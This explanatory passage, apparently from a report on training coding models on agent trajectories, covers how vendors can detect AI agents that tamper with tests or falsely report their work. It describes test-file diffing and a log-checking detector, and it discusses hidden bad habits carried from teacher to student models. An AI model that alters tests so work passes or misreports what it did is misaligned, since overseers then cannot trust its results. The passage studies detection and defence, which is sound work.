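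Test tampering and false reports are also the faults a vendor can do most about. Comparing test files before and after a session reveals tampering without anyone having to know the right answer, though someone still has to decide whether a changed test was a legitimate part of the job. For false reports, Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. A vendor could mask the flagged claims in training and keep the work that led up to them.

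Hidden traits are a greater concern when a company trains on its own models' outputs. Grok 4.6 learned from Grok 4.5's trajectories, and the two probably share a base model, so Grok 4.6 could have picked up a bad habit even from trajectories that passed SpaceXAI's automated checks. Raptor mini is another possible case, since Microsoft built it on an OpenAI model and GPT sessions might come from a closely related model. Reading more of the training data would help little in either case. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks, where a changed default is most likely to show.
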